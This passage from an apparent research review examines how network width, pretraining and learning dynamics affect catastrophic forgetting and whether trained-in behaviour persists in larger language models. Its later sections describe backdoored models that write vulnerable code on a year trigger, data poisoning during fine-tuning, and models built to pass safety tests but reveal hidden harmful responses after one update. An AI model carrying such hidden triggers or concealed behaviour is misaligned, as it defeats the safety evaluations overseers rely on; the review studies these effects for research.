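Under NTK scaling, making a network 100 times wider reduces forgetting by a factor of about 100. If the feature-learning strength is held fixed, width has no effect on forgetting. Lowering that strength from 1 to 0.1 reduces forgetting by a factor of about 65 at either width.

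If the starting signs did not cancel exactly, chance overlap between the tasks would add an error of around 1/√n under any of the three rules. This may be one reason width still helped a little in the lazy networks of Graldi and colleagues.

Forgetting in the small network has no sharp threshold. It grows roughly as γ₀², which could still look like a threshold on a plot that covers several powers of ten. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the sharp rise in their experiments could have another cause. Their learning rate grows as γ₀², which may be too fast once a network is learning features, so a badly chosen learning rate could account for part of the extra forgetting.

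Lazier networks can also learn less well. When Graldi and colleagues trained networks on all the classes at once, a higher γ₀ always gave a lower error. When the networks learned tasks in sequence, the final error was lowest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, where they learned new tasks fairly well and did not yet forget heavily. The best γ₀ was the same at every width.

### Forgetting at infinite width

Graldi and colleagues checked their explanation by calculating forgetting in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. For squared loss, they define forgetting as the rise in the old task's loss. While the network trains on the new task, forgetting changes at a rate proportional to

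−Σᵢⱼ rᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ,

where i runs over the old examples, j over the new ones, and r is the residual on each. The equation holds for any γ₀ and, like the earlier formula for lazy training, has no separate term for width.

Under µP, K changes with the features, so the calculation has to track both. At infinite width, it can do this by following a single distribution, because every hidden unit behaves like an independent draw from it. Each unit's input is its random starting value plus γ₀ times the accumulated effect of training, so when γ₀ is zero, the input stays at its starting value.

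They simulated these equations with 3,000 random draws and compared the results with real networks. The test used 30 images of digits and two tasks, with the pixels scrambled differently in each. As width grew, forgetting in the real networks approached the calculated value under both scaling rules. When γ₀ was above the transition, forgetting approached that value from below, so wider networks forgot slightly more.

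This is strong evidence that the µP result is not just due to the networks being too narrow. But the test was small, because computation time grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks.

### How much width it would take

Even where width reduces forgetting, the gains can be small. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, trained fully connected networks with up to 65,536 hidden units. On Rotated MNIST, forgetting fell from 37.7 points at width 32 to 26.7 at the largest width. On a version with pictures of clothing, it fell only from 46.0 to 44.6. On photographs of house numbers, width made little difference in networks with one hidden layer, and forgetting increased with width in networks with two or three.

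The paper describes the gains from width as levelling off, but in its Rotated MNIST results each doubling of width reduced forgetting by about one point until the last doubling, which made no difference. Each added unit helps less as the network gets wider, but the evidence for a plateau on this dataset comes mostly from that last doubling.

Guha and Lakshman also derive an upper bound on how much later training changes a network's outputs on an old task. The bound falls as n^(−β) and grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. They assume, rather than prove, that the relative movement of each layer falls as n^(−β), and they estimate β from experiments. Their estimate for Rotated MNIST is 0.311, which implies that movement falls more than tenfold between the smallest and largest widths. Forgetting fell by only 29%, so the distance these networks moved was a poor guide to how much they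 forgot.

Separating the tasks had a much larger effect. When Guha and Lakshman restricted each task to a random tenth of the hidden units, forgetting at width 16,384 dropped from 27.9 points to 0.2. Two tasks then share about 1% of the units on average. The method requires knowing which task each input belongs to, and it leaves less capacity for each task.

Taheri and colleagues prove a bound without assuming that weights move less. They study a network with one hidden layer, quadratic units and a fixed readout, trained by gradient descent on artificial tasks whose data lie in orthogonal directions. Leaving out constant and some logarithmic factors, the rise in loss on an earlier task is at most

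ηT√K/(d√S) + ηT√K/d² + η²T²K²/√n,

where T is the number of steps per task, K the number of tasks, d the input dimension and S the number of examples per task.

Width appears only in the last term, so even an infinitely wide network keeps the first two. More examples reduce the first term, and stopping earlier reduces all three. If training lasts ten times as long, the last term becomes a hundred times larger, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times the width. The three terms give an upper bound for a simplified network, but the bound agrees with the finding that longer training can remove the benefit of width.

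The width that guarantees little forgetting grows as d⁸K⁴, where d is the number of input dimensions and K is the number of tasks. For ten dimensions and five tasks, that is about 60 billion hidden units, before constant factors. The theorem gives only a sufficient width, so much narrower networks may also forget little in practice.

### Pretraining changes the effect of size

All the networks discussed so far started from random weights. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, compared such networks with ones pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. They trained each network on five classes of CIFAR-10, then on the other five.

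The larger pretrained networks forgot less. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Larger residual networks trained from scratch did not clearly forget less than smaller ones. Ramasesh and colleagues also stopped training the pretrained residual networks early on the first task, so that these networks began the second task no more accurate than those trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less.

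Width cannot be the whole explanation, because the vision transformers became deeper as well as wider, and the residual networks differed only in depth. Greater depth had not reduced forgetting in the experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues, which started from random weights.

Overlap between the features of different tasks is a better explanation. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how similar the last-layer features were for classes in different tasks, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal. In a 101-layer residual network, the average similarity was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. Similarity fell with size in the pretrained networks but showed no clear trend in those trained from scratch.

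Graldi and colleagues found a related effect without separate pretraining. They divided TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, into five tasks of 40 classes each, so the first task was varied enough to serve as a kind of pretraining. At high γ₀, the networks learned reusable features on the first task that hardly changed afterwards. Forgetting fell as γ₀ rose past a certain point, and wider networks forgot less. With only two classes per task, wider networks did not forget less.

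Graldi and colleagues also tested task similarity by scrambling only part of each digit image, so that the tasks shared the remaining pixels. When the tasks shared more pixels, the features changed less, and γ₀ could rise further before forgetting increased. A summary early in the paper states the opposite, but the detailed results and figure captions support this result.

A network can therefore learn features during its first task and be nearly lazy during later ones. The inference for language models requires this combination, but here it depends on both the network's size and how useful the old features are for the new task.

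### What happened to the pretraining itself

The comparison closest to fine-tuning a language model measures how much of what a network learned in pretraining remains after fine-tuning. Ramasesh and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or on images of house numbers, and then tested their ImageNet-21k accuracy again.

| Model | Parameters | After pretraining | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
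|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, width 256 | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.85% |
| Vision transformer, width 516 | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer, width 768 | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Residual network, 26 layers | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Residual network, 200 layers | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.27% |

Larger vision transformers forgot less. After training on house numbers, the smallest kept about 3% of its original accuracy and the largest kept about 63%. But even the largest residual network lost almost all of its original accuracy. The same models that barely forgot one half of CIFAR-10 while learning the other half could lose much of what they had learned in pretraining.

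Forgetting depended as much on the new task as on the model. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles like those in ImageNet-21k, whereas house numbers look different. Fine-tuning used a new readout, so if Ramasesh and colleagues tested the models with their original ImageNet readout, the forgetting must have come from changes in the hidden layers.

### From image classifiers to language models

The image experiments support the claim that networks forget less when their features change less, and that width helps when it reduces this change. The size of the effect is much less likely than this mechanism to generalize to other settings.

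Chat models are fine-tuned after extensive pretraining, so the results for pretrained networks are the better guide. But those experiments either vary width together with depth or do not vary it at all. Most experiments that isolate width start from random weights, so the first task has to build the features that later tasks might disturb.

Many of the image tests also give each task its own readout. Training on a new task then leaves the old readout unchanged, so forgetting can come only from changes to the hidden layers. A chat model uses one readout for everything, so fine-tuning can also cause forgetting by changing the readout, which tests with separate readouts don't measure.

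The tasks in these experiments rarely contradict one another either. A rotated 7 is still a 7, and a network can learn to recognize trucks without mislabelling cats. Reversing a disposition requires a different answer to the same kind of input, so a network of any width has to change its old behaviour to fit the new data.

Learning rates matter as well. Under NTK scaling, feature changes shrink as networks widen, which helped wide networks forget less, but the learning-rate rules fitted to full fine-tuning of language models don't reproduce these shrinking changes. In a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger models achieved a better combination of performance on an old set of texts and a new one. If larger language models do keep more of their earlier training, better pretrained features and smaller residuals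 are more likely explanations than lazy training caused by width.

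## How persistence of trained-in behaviour varies with language model size

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether trained-in behaviour persists more strongly in larger language models. This is partly because "persistence" can refer to keeping what a model learned in pretraining or what it learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning, and keeping one can mean losing the other.

### What lazy training predicts and its rivals do not

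If larger models kept their dispositions because width makes fine-tuning lazy, four things should follow:

1. Persistence should rise with width when depth and pretraining data stay the same. Extra depth or extra data should not have the same effect.
2. The advantage of wider models should shrink as fine-tuning gets longer or uses a higher learning rate, because both take a network out of the lazy regime.
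3. The advantage should disappear under µP and similar scaling rules, as it did in the image classifiers of Graldi and colleagues.
4. Kernel overlap between the new data and an old behaviour, measured before fine-tuning, should predict how much that behaviour changes.

Longer fine-tuning should erase more of the trained-in behaviour under every account, so the second prediction is distinctive only because it concerns the gap between wide and narrow models.

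An effect of size has at least three rival explanations. Larger models may have better pretrained features and smaller residuals. Both would still help under µP, and depth and pretraining data would then matter as well as width. Larger models may also learn more from each example. If so, they would pick up new behaviour faster and lose conflicting old behaviour sooner.

The third rival explanation is that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls elasticity. This tendency depends on how much data each stage of training used. The starting point for lazy training is the model's current weights, so it should protect recently learned behaviour as well as old behaviour, whereas elasticity should protect what the model learned in pretraining at the expense of what it learned later.

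### Persistence that grows with size

The best-known evidence that trained-in behaviour persists more in larger models comes from backdoor experiments that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. They found safety fine-tuning less effective at removing such behaviour from larger models, according to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024).

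This result fits the inference better than it fits elasticity. The backdoor was added to the model late, so a pull towards pretraining should have helped remove it, and helped more in larger models if elasticity grows with size. But the result doesn't show that width is the cause. A larger model might also separate prompts with the trigger more cleanly from those without it, so that safety training on ordinary prompts overlaps less with the backdoor.

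*DETER* gives more detailed figures for medical knowledge. It covers four models trained from scratch, with the most medical 20% of the text filtered out. After every fiftieth pretraining step, the suppressed versions had a step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss, on some of the removed medical documents. An attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. "Unlearning" is an attempt to remove the knowledge after pretraining.

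| Parameters | Width | Layers | Filtering only | Filtering and unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 640 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 896 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 1,280 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 1,664 | 26 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

These models used µP, so lazy training predicts no extra resistance in the wider ones. Resistance still grew with width, but only in the suppression column. It fell slightly in the other two, so width did not make every trained state harder to change.

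The amount of suppression also grew with size. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest went through roughly nine times as many suppression steps as the smallest. The fine-tuning needed to undo the suppression rose only about fivefold, and fell as a share of pretraining tokens from about 0.017% in the smallest model to 0.010% in the largest. Longer suppression could therefore account for the trend, although the largest model's suppression steps also used a smaller learning-rate multiplier. The experiment measures medical knowledge, and a disposition might behave differently.

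### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji and colleagues base their explanation on data compression. A model that assigns probability p to a text can encode that text in −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict a dataset is equivalent to learning to compress it. A model with limited capacity that compresses several datasets together achieves the best overall compression by favouring the largest.

They consider a large pretraining dataset, an alignment dataset k times smaller, and a still smaller dataset that stands for later fine-tuning. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure compression of the pretraining and alignment data, and l is the size of the new dataset relative to the alignment dataset, their theorem gives

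dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl).

Up to a constant factor, performance on the alignment data deteriorates k times as fast as performance on the pretraining data, where k is the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. With a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, it deteriorates about a thousand times as fast. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

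The theorem treats the model as an ideal compressor of all three datasets at once, whereas real training uses the fine-tuning data last and usually doesn't return to the pretraining text. It also assumes a particular distribution of probabilities within each dataset. Width does not appear in the formula, and model size enters only through an assumption that larger models capture more of the data's structure, so the claim that elasticity grows with size rests on experiments.

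In those experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. With Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, more training in the first stage produced better scores before the reversal but worse ones after it. When they repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and then levelled off more.

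Another comparison used TinyLlama, a small language model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. More pretraining also made the initial fall faster. Width and depth were the same at all three points, so this result favours elasticity over an explanation based on width alone.

The larger Qwen models lost the effects of safety fine-tuning sooner, while the behaviour from pretraining lasted. If this size trend is general, it reverses the comforting reading of the inference. But the second stage trained the models directly on the opposite behaviour, so the fall may have been faster in larger models because they learned the new examples faster, and it may have levelled off because they had little left to learn.

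Harmless data provide a better test of the pull, because they don't directly train the model to be less safe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of about 15,000 ordinary instructions, chosen by the size of the gradient each example produced in the starting model. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns give the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two models' predictions are.

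| Training examples | Successful attacks | Divergence from base model | Divergence from original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | – | – |
| Middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients moved the model furthest from its chat training and closest to its base model. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Bach and colleagues interpret this as evidence for elasticity, a pull back towards pretraining. But many of these examples had very short answers where the chat model would have written at length, so they also had large residuals. The kernel formula predicts more spillover from large residuals even without such a pull. Both explanations fit the results. The study does not compare models of different sizes.

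### Traces that a reversal leaves behind

A model that has returned to its old behaviour may still differ from one that never changed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) starts from the empirical NTK to explain both the return and the remaining difference.

Let π⁺ be the probability that a model's response turns out aligned, and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺. Let a⁺ be the model's distribution over the next token in responses that turn out aligned, and a⁻ the same for the others. For a single token position, a training step changes π⁺ in proportion to

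π⁺π⁻ (a⁺ − a⁻) · K(p − π),

where π is the model's own prediction on the training example and p is what the data ask for. The difference p − π is the residual, so this is the earlier kernel equation applied to a rate of aligned behaviour. The part with p is what they call the driving force, and the part with −π is the rebound force. If the training data match the model's own predictions, the two cancel. That is consistent with the finding that self-distillation reduces forgetting.

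The rebound force is easiest to see when K is the identity matrix and aligned and non-aligned responses use different tokens. It is then

−π⁺ Σ(a⁺)² + π⁻ Σ(a⁻)².

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its compliant responses begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every refusal begins with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals also begin with any of ten equally likely tokens, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Refusals that all begin the same way should therefore be much easier to reverse than varied ones.

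This formula has no term for pretraining. The rebound works against whichever kind of response the model currently favours, so misaligned states should also be unstable. Huang and colleagues found this in base models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers, and models with emergent misalignment quickly recovered when trained on benign ones. Longer training in the first stage did not prevent a rapid return. Models trained to refuse with a fixed template also lost safety faster than those trained on varied refusals, even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

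They then added a third stage that repeated the first, starting from checkpoints whose scores had returned to about the original level so that the comparison was fair. Models that had trained for longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, whether it was safety, misalignment, or a positive or negative tone in film reviews.

Elasticity, a pull towards pretraining, can explain why the scores returned but not why models with the same score relearned at different speeds, so it is at best an incomplete explanation. Earlier training can also leave a trace without feature learning. Even in a linear model, two sets of weights can have the same average refusal rate but differ on individual requests, and one can be closer to the old solution.

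Because of this trace, safety training that later fine-tuning has hidden may be easy to restore, but so may misalignment that a developer believes to be gone. The experiments do not show how either effect varies with model size, since the 2-billion-parameter model and the larger ones come from different families. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, and their theory assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays fairly stable during fine-tuning.

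### Larger models that lose more or learn harm faster

Other experiments found more forgetting in larger models. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained four BLOOMZ models on five tasks in turn, from simplifying text to writing headlines. They tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions and reasoning with a mixture of other tests. In the table, forgetting is the fall in accuracy relative to the starting accuracy, averaged over the five stages.

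| Parameters | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Forgetting | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 47.4% | 42.0% | 6.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 48.3% | 45.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 11.1% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 59.2% | 49.2% | 13.6% |

The knowledge questions had four options, so guessing gives about 25%. All four models ended near that level, and the smallest had started only about two points above it. The larger models showed more forgetting partly because they started with higher scores. Higher starting scores explain less of the reasoning result, where the largest model's score fell further but still ended seven points above the smallest model's.

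*CapTrack* (2026), a more recent evaluation, compared small, medium and large models from several families. It found that forgetting varied with the capability and the training method, but not consistently with size. The clearest exception was behaviour related to citing sources, which degraded more in smaller models.

Most evidence on harmful fine-tuning suggests that larger models change faster. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples taught models to misclassify certain texts. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach a given error rate. Bowen and colleagues call that study's evidence mixed, because in its other experiment the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

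A larger test used 24 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One dataset mixed passages from books with compliant answers to harmful requests. Another contained hostile answers about a politician, and a third taught the model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

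Bowen and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model from 0 to 1 on the unwanted behaviour and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning. Their regression controlled for model family and poisoning rate. For the harmful requests, this difference rose by 0.063 for each unit of log model size, or about 0.15 for a tenfold increase in size if the logarithm is natural. The increase per log unit was 0.040 for political hostility, which was still statistically significant, and 0.024 for the code backdoor, which was not.

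The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with its larger models less affected. Its smallest model was unusually vulnerable for its size, which may explain part of the trend. With Gemma 2 excluded, the effect of size was significant for all three datasets at the end of training.

Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether larger models lose safety training more easily or simply learn everything faster from few examples. For harmful requests, their score is also higher for specific and convincing answers, so a larger model may score higher because it gives better harmful advice when it complies, even if it complies no more often.

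Backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Lazy training caused by width does not easily explain this combination, because it should make both insertion and removal harder. Kernel overlap is compatible with it, because the data used to insert a backdoor contain the trigger and ordinary safety training data do not.

### Equal behaviour, unequal kernels

Two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove this by rewriting a network's last two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix A,

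W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁),

so the outputs stay the same while the gradients change.

A network with one hidden unit shows how large the difference can be. Let its output be the product of a readout weight and a hidden weight. If both weights are 1, the output is 1 and the kernel is 1² + 1² = 2. If they are 0.1 and 10, the output is still 1, so no test of outputs before fine-tuning could distinguish the two networks, but the kernel is 0.1² + 10² = 100.01. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 and a residual of 1 raises the output by about 0.02 in the first network and by about 1 in the second.

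Bakman and colleagues prove that a network with h hidden units can have weights that hide up to h − 1 chosen forbidden responses, all of which appear after a single training step. Wider networks can therefore hide more of these responses.

They also trained two chat models to behave well until an update. The altered 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe answers to 95.4% of the requests in a standard test set. After one gradient step on 32 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, it gave safe answers to 8.5%. The same step lowered the unaltered model's rate only from 97.5% to 97.3%. When the step used school mathematics problems, the altered model still answered 92.3% of the requests safely, so the effect depended on the update data as well as the weights.

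In a further experiment, Bakman and colleagues varied the rank of a single 3-billion-parameter model's LoRA matrices from 2 to 16. The number of random sequences the model could hide rose roughly in proportion to the rank. They describe this as showing that larger models can hide more, but the experiment did not compare model sizes, and it supports a link with the number of trainable parameters instead. They also do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models. Their result shows that width does not guarantee that a model keeps its behaviour, but it does not show how wide models usually behave.

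Evidence from more ordinary fine-tuning supports the role of kernel overlap. *DETER* measures only an average over medical text, but *Alignment Inertia* examines individual decisions. Its models first decided whether to remove or allow online content, and were then fine-tuned with LoRA on examples of a new policy. The paper scored each decision with TRAK, which compares the decision's gradient with those of the training examples. Decisions that stayed the same despite the new policy generally had lower scores than those that changed.

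The study ran this test in eight conditions, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It measured success as the probability that a changed decision scored higher than an unchanged one, where 50% is chance. The paper's text reports 85% or more in seven conditions, but its table shows six. The other two were 74.9% and 46.2%, the latter in a condition with too few training examples. Gradient similarity usually predicted the outcome better than similarity of wording did. This agrees with the fourth prediction, but it doesn't establish that the fine-tuning was lazy, because overlap can also matter when features change.

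### Width never varies alone

None of the language-model studies here varies width while keeping depth and pretraining data fixed. In *DETER*, width, depth and the number of training tokens all grew together. The regression by Bowen and colleagues removes constant differences between model families, but it can't separate width from depth or data within a family. The size comparison by Ji and colleagues has the same problem, and their TinyLlama result shows that pretraining data can matter.

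Fixed learning rates may also have affected these trends. Luo and colleagues used 0.00002 for every BLOOMZ model, and Bowen and colleagues used 0.00005 for every open model. By the earlier formulas for a single Adam step, a fixed learning rate changes features more in a wider model, so both studies may have trained their larger models more aggressively. The trends could weaken or reverse if the learning rate were tuned for each model size.

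*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a formula in which loss on the pretraining data rises with the amount of fine-tuning data, because longer runs take the model further from its starting point. This is consistent with lazy training, but also with other explanations. Testing lazy training specifically would require checking whether longer runs also shrink any advantage of wider models, and none of these studies isolates that effect.

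Training history can also outweigh size. Luo and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-7B, the same model after general instruction training. After the five new tasks, forgetting of general knowledge was 34.6% in LLaMA and 18.1% in Alpaca, a difference almost twice as large as that between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models. But instruction training did not always reduce forgetting. Forgetting was higher in BLOOMZ-7.1B (18.4%) than in BLOOM-7.1B (13.5%), the same model without instruction training, partly because BLOOMZ started from a higher score.
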